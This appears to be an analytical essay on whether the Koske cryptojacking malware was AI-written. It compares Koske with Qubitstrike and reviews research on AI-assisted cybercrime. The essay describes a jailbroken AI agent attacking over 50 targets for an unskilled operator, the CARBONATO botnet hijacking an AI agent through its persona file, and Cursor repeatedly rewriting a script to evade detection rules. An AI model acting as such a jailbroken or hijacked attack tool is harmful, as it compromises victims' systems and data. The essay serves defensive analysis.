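Aqua could strengthen its case without finding the operators' prompts. It could name the detector and say which version Morag used, whether he gave it the whole script, and whether the score stayed high with the comments removed. It could also run the detector on several hundred malicious shell scripts from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and report how many it flagged. Those scripts would provide the missing false-positive rate and show how often people who write malware write tidy comments.

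Others could look for leftover text if they had a copy of the script with its dangerous parts disabled. Aqua's list of file hashes covers the rootkit and two miners but not the script, which the AI claim depends on. Researchers could also sort Koske and a set of older scripts by likely author without knowing which was which. Neither Aqua nor the baco.sk analyst has reported such a test.

Earlier versions of Koske might be the most useful evidence. Two of the image links Aqua published include the label "v14", which suggests the operators had gone through a number of versions by July 2025. If Aqua or anyone else has kept some of them, comparing them could show whether the script grew through small corrections, as hand-written code often does, or in large, finished sections.

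## What Koske shows about the skill needed to write malware

### Cryptojacking without AI

If AI made Koske's author more capable, Koske should be better than what the same person could have put together without AI. Someone attacking open Jupyter servers could already put together quite good malware without it.

Qubitstrike is a close comparison. Cado Security Labs, now part of Darktrace, caught this cryptojacking campaign in its Jupyter honeypot. In *Qubitstrike*, Bill (2023) describes an attacker who connected from a Tunisian address, opened the built-in terminal and entered a few commands over 195 seconds, which suggests a person was typing. The last command fetched a shell script that carried out most of the rest of the attack.

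| | Qubitstrike (2023) | Koske (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Script on a code-hosting site | Script at the end of a panda picture |
| Mining | XMRig, a public miner for Monero | Mostly public miners, for 18 coins |
| Hiding | Public kernel rootkit, or an LD_PRELOAD library if that fails | LD_PRELOAD library |
| Restarting | Scheduled tasks | Scheduled tasks, a system service, start-up and login files |
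| Stealing cloud credentials | Yes | Not reported |
| Spreading to other machines | Yes, using saved SSH connections | Not reported |

Koske has more ways of restarting than Qubitstrike and can mine more kinds of coin, but Qubitstrike steals credentials, spreads by itself and tries to install a kind of rootkit that is harder to remove. Qubitstrike also has fallbacks like the ones Aqua called "AI-like" in Koske. For example, it can fetch its miner with Python if the usual download tools are missing.

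Qubitstrike's author didn't have to invent much of this. Bill writes that such campaigns often steal or repurpose techniques from similar malware, and that earlier groups had used the same rootkit, Diamorphine. The script's list of rival miners to shut down includes programs with names ending in ".jpg", so cryptojackers were apparently already disguising miners as pictures, though perhaps more crudely than Koske's operators did.

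ChatGPT had been public for almost a year by then, so Qubitstrike's author could have used it too. Bill reports no sign of this. Both XMRig and Diamorphine are years older than ChatGPT.

### Techniques, labour and access

An LLM could have given Koske's author a technique that criminals did not already have, saved the author time on a script they could have written anyway, or enabled them to write a script they otherwise could not have written.

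Koske shows little sign of a new technique. Aqua Security first describes its evasion and persistence as "unusual and boosted by AI", but later says in the same report that the attackers "employed common techniques throughout the attack". The second description fits better. Even the panda images, the most distinctive part, rely on a long-standing feature of the JPEG format.

An LLM plausibly saved labour, because it can write a 2,000-line script much faster than most people can. But nobody has published when work on Koske began. The GitHub account that hosted one of its miners was about a year old, so the script could have taken a weekend or many months.

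Another case gives a better idea of how much time AI can save. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports research by the security company Sygnia on a lone attacker who used AI to carry out several well-known cloud attacks. The operation took 72 hours. It would normally have taken weeks, though this is an estimate because nobody ran the same attack without AI. AI clearly improved the attacker's speed rather than their technique.

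It is unclear whether AI let Koske's author do something they could not otherwise have done, because the author's skill is unknown. Aqua left that question open, and the code does not settle it. A novice might have left in the circular proxy search without understanding it, but so might an expert who never tested it. The operators also had to host the images, set up the shortened links and arrange to receive the coins. This suggests some competence at running an operation, but a poor programmer could have that too.

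### What low-skilled attackers get from AI

According to Security Boulevard, Morag thinks AI-generated malware is close to matching or surpassing human-built malware. Koske is reasonable evidence for this if the standard is an ordinary cryptojacking script. But Koske does not seem better than Qubitstrike overall, and neither is close to the best malware that people write.

Researchers at the security company Expel are much less impressed. Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, interviewed two of them, Aaron Walton and Marcus Hutchins. Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, tried writing malware with AI, both using his experience as a developer and acting as if he had no prior knowledge. He mostly got malware that didn't work when he acted as a novice. When he used his expertise, AI sped up his work somewhat but gave him no technique he couldn't have found himself.

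Hutchins also considered attackers of middling skill. He argues that LLMs tend to suggest the most common techniques, which in malware are also the ones that security products detect most often. He thinks behavioural detection would catch such malware however often an LLM rewrote it. This fits Koske fairly well, but behavioural detection only helps if it is installed, and an owner who leaves JupyterLab open to the internet may well not have installed it.

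The interview gives no details of Hutchins's tests, such as which models he used or how many attempts he made. Experts also find it hard to act like novices. A real novice might spend weeks pasting error messages back into the chatbot, or might give up much sooner than Hutchins did. The interview dates from April 2026, so newer models may do better.

Scholes sums up the change as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more people can carry out attacks cheaply but the best attacks are no better. This seems to conflict with Hutchins's finding that novices get malware that doesn't work, but both could be true if AI mainly helps people who already know a little.

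*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied what criminals write to each other about AI. The researchers collected 97,895 forum threads that mentioned AI, from November 2022 to December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 closely. Low-skilled users found little use for AI coding tools, because they could already get ready-made scripts. The people who benefited were mostly skilled already, and used AI much as they had used cheat sheets and code pasted from websites.

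This seriously weakens the idea that AI opened cryptojacking to novices, since a novice could already copy a script like Qubitstrike's. But forum posts are an imperfect record, because someone who builds a working miner has little reason to announce it. The data also ends before 2026, when much more capable AI agents became available.

Cisco Talos had more direct evidence in August 2026, when it analysed prompt logs from attackers' own AI tools, which the attackers had exposed online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Talos found that novices could make malicious tools that technically worked, but struggled to improve or repair them. Skilled attackers achieved far more with the same kind of help.

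One person with little understanding of programming got a model to write tools for flooding targets with traffic, then complained that the hijacked devices were not connecting properly. Another, who was good at running bulk email but weaker at programming, had AI build a large email platform. The AI then spent much of the recorded time fixing faults its own earlier changes had caused.

The closest case to Koske involves a Turkish-speaking operator who got into other people's machines through torrent programs with default or weak passwords and used them to mine Monero. At its peak, the operation had 582 miners connected. Talos rated the operator as intermediate, with novice-to-intermediate programming skills. The operator used AI across their servers, but the recovered conversations don't link AI to the mining tools. If researchers had found only the miner and evidence that its owner used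 AI, they could easily have assumed that AI wrote the miner.

The Talos finding may be partly circular. The researchers judged attackers' skill partly from the logs and the tools recovered with them, so getting impressive results from AI may have made someone seem more skilled. The difference between novices' and experts' results is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) seems at first to contradict Talos. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques, and the most skilled about 20.

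These averages measure the range of techniques people used the model for, not how well any of them worked. An attacker can use 16 techniques badly, so novices could still have gotten much worse results. The selection of accounts may also narrow the gap. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's longer report, that they chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. A novice who asked for one script and gave up would probably not be among them.

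Anthropic also has no comparable figure for attackers working without AI. Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced, mature operation five years ago. Qubitstrike is a reason to doubt this, at least for cryptojacking, because on a rough count it uses at least 15 techniques from the same catalogue, and its author had plenty of earlier malware to copy. A long list of techniques was a poor guide to a cryptojacker's skill even before LLMs, so we can infer little about the skill of Koske's author from the techniques it uses.

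The strongest recent evidence that AI lets unskilled people carry out attacks comes from November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* describes a French-speaking operator investigated by the security company SOCRadar. Over nine days, the operator gave an AI agent 1,801 plain-language orders and attacked more than 50 targets, stealing data that included an insurer's customer database. The operator could not find their own output files, so it seems very unlikely that they could have done all this without the AI. However, the break-in at the insurer relied on a known flaw for which attack code was already public.

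That agent could write and run tools throughout the attack. If Koske's author was a novice, they would have had to take code from a 2025 model and get it working on strangers' servers. The 2026 case is therefore much better evidence of what an unskilled attacker can do now than of who could have made Koske.

### Detecting malware by its AI style

The experiment by Roedig and colleagues at University College Cork is relevant to novices and to how defenders should respond. They had Cursor write static rules that recognised its original script for stealing a folder. Then they asked for a version that the rules would miss, had Cursor update the rules to catch it, and repeated the cycle until they had seven versions, including the original. Each of the six new versions evaded the rules that existed when Cursor wrote it. When run, all seven scripts still opened the folder, packed it into an archive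 and connected to the receiving server.

The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker with limited programming expertise could do this, but they played the attacker themselves. Their requests specified the type of archive, the method of transfer and the detection program to get past, which a real novice might not know to ask for. The script also sent its data to a server on the same machine, so nobody had to break into a computer or diagnose any failures there. The experiment shows that Cursor can follow these instructions, but it didn't test how many novices would think to give them.

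The static rules were also fairly easy to get around. Cursor had written them too, and the researchers acknowledge that a person would probably have made them more general. The behavioural test made detection easier, because one of its tools had rules naming the folder and the network connection to watch, which a defender would not normally know in advance. The general result is still convincing, since a script can't steal a folder without reading it, but the experiment does not show how well behavioural detection would work on an ordinary server.

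Aqua recommends, among other measures, looking for comment styles, wordiness and structure typical of LLMs. Cursor can disguise these signs on request, but the Cork researchers deliberately left comments and variable names readable in their main test, and the final version still has neat explanatory comments. A detector based on style might have caught that version, but only because the researchers had left the signs visible.

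Such a detector would also flag harmless scripts, because administrators use LLMs too. If a company runs 1,000 harmless LLM-written scripts for every malicious one, even a detector that recognised LLM-written code perfectly would raise 1,000 false alarms for each malicious script it caught. It would also miss malicious scripts that people wrote themselves.

Style is more useful to an analyst who already has a piece of malware and wants to know how someone made it. Walton, for example, looks for emojis in the comments. For protecting a server, Aqua's other advice to block suspicious programs compiled on the server itself is better, since this could stop Koske's rootkit whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

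### Aqua's forecast

Morag called AI-powered malware "the real game-changer" because he expected it to adapt its behaviour in real time. BlackMamba had already demonstrated a version of this. Two cases from 2026 help show how far criminals have adopted the idea.

In February 2026, Bill and Jones described a Python script that Darktrace had caught in a honeypot. The script broke into web servers through a flaw called React2Shell and installed XMRig on them. Bill and Jones concluded from its thorough comments and the result of an AI detector that AI had written all of it. The evidence for Koske is of much the same kind. They do not report that the script calls a model while it runs, so it is another case of AI-generated malware and does not support Morag's forecast.

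Bill and Jones think the case shows that low-skilled attackers can now produce working attack tools quickly, and write that a single session with a model was enough. They publish no record of that session and no independent evidence of the attacker's skill. A comment in the script marks one function as the actual attack method and warns against modifying it. The attacker may have pasted in an existing exploit and had a model build the rest around it, which would make this partly another case of reuse.

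The attack worked, and AI may have made the malware easier to build, but cryptojacking on this scale earned little. The mining pool's public statistics showed 91 infected machines and total earnings of about £5. The reported rate was £1.33 a day, or about one and a half pence per machine.

CARBONATO, the Docker botnet from September 2026, does call a model while it runs. ThreatDown found that it installs Hermes Agent, an open-source AI agent, with its code unchanged. It replaces only the agent's persona file, using 39 lines of instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026), an operator sends a task through Telegram, the agent passes it to an LLM, and the LLM writes commands for the agent to run on the victim's machine. The agent then sends the results back to the operator.

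This partly confirms Morag's forecast. The operators can request a new task on each machine without writing the commands themselves. But a conventional shell script sets up their remote access, and scheduled tasks and watchdog scripts restart the malware if someone removes it. The operators mainly use the model to carry out their instructions after they gain access, and The Hacker News does not describe it rewriting the malware to avoid detection.

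CARBONATO's operators were about as careless as their victims. They left the Docker registry where they stored their software open without a password, which is how ThreatDown discovered the operation.
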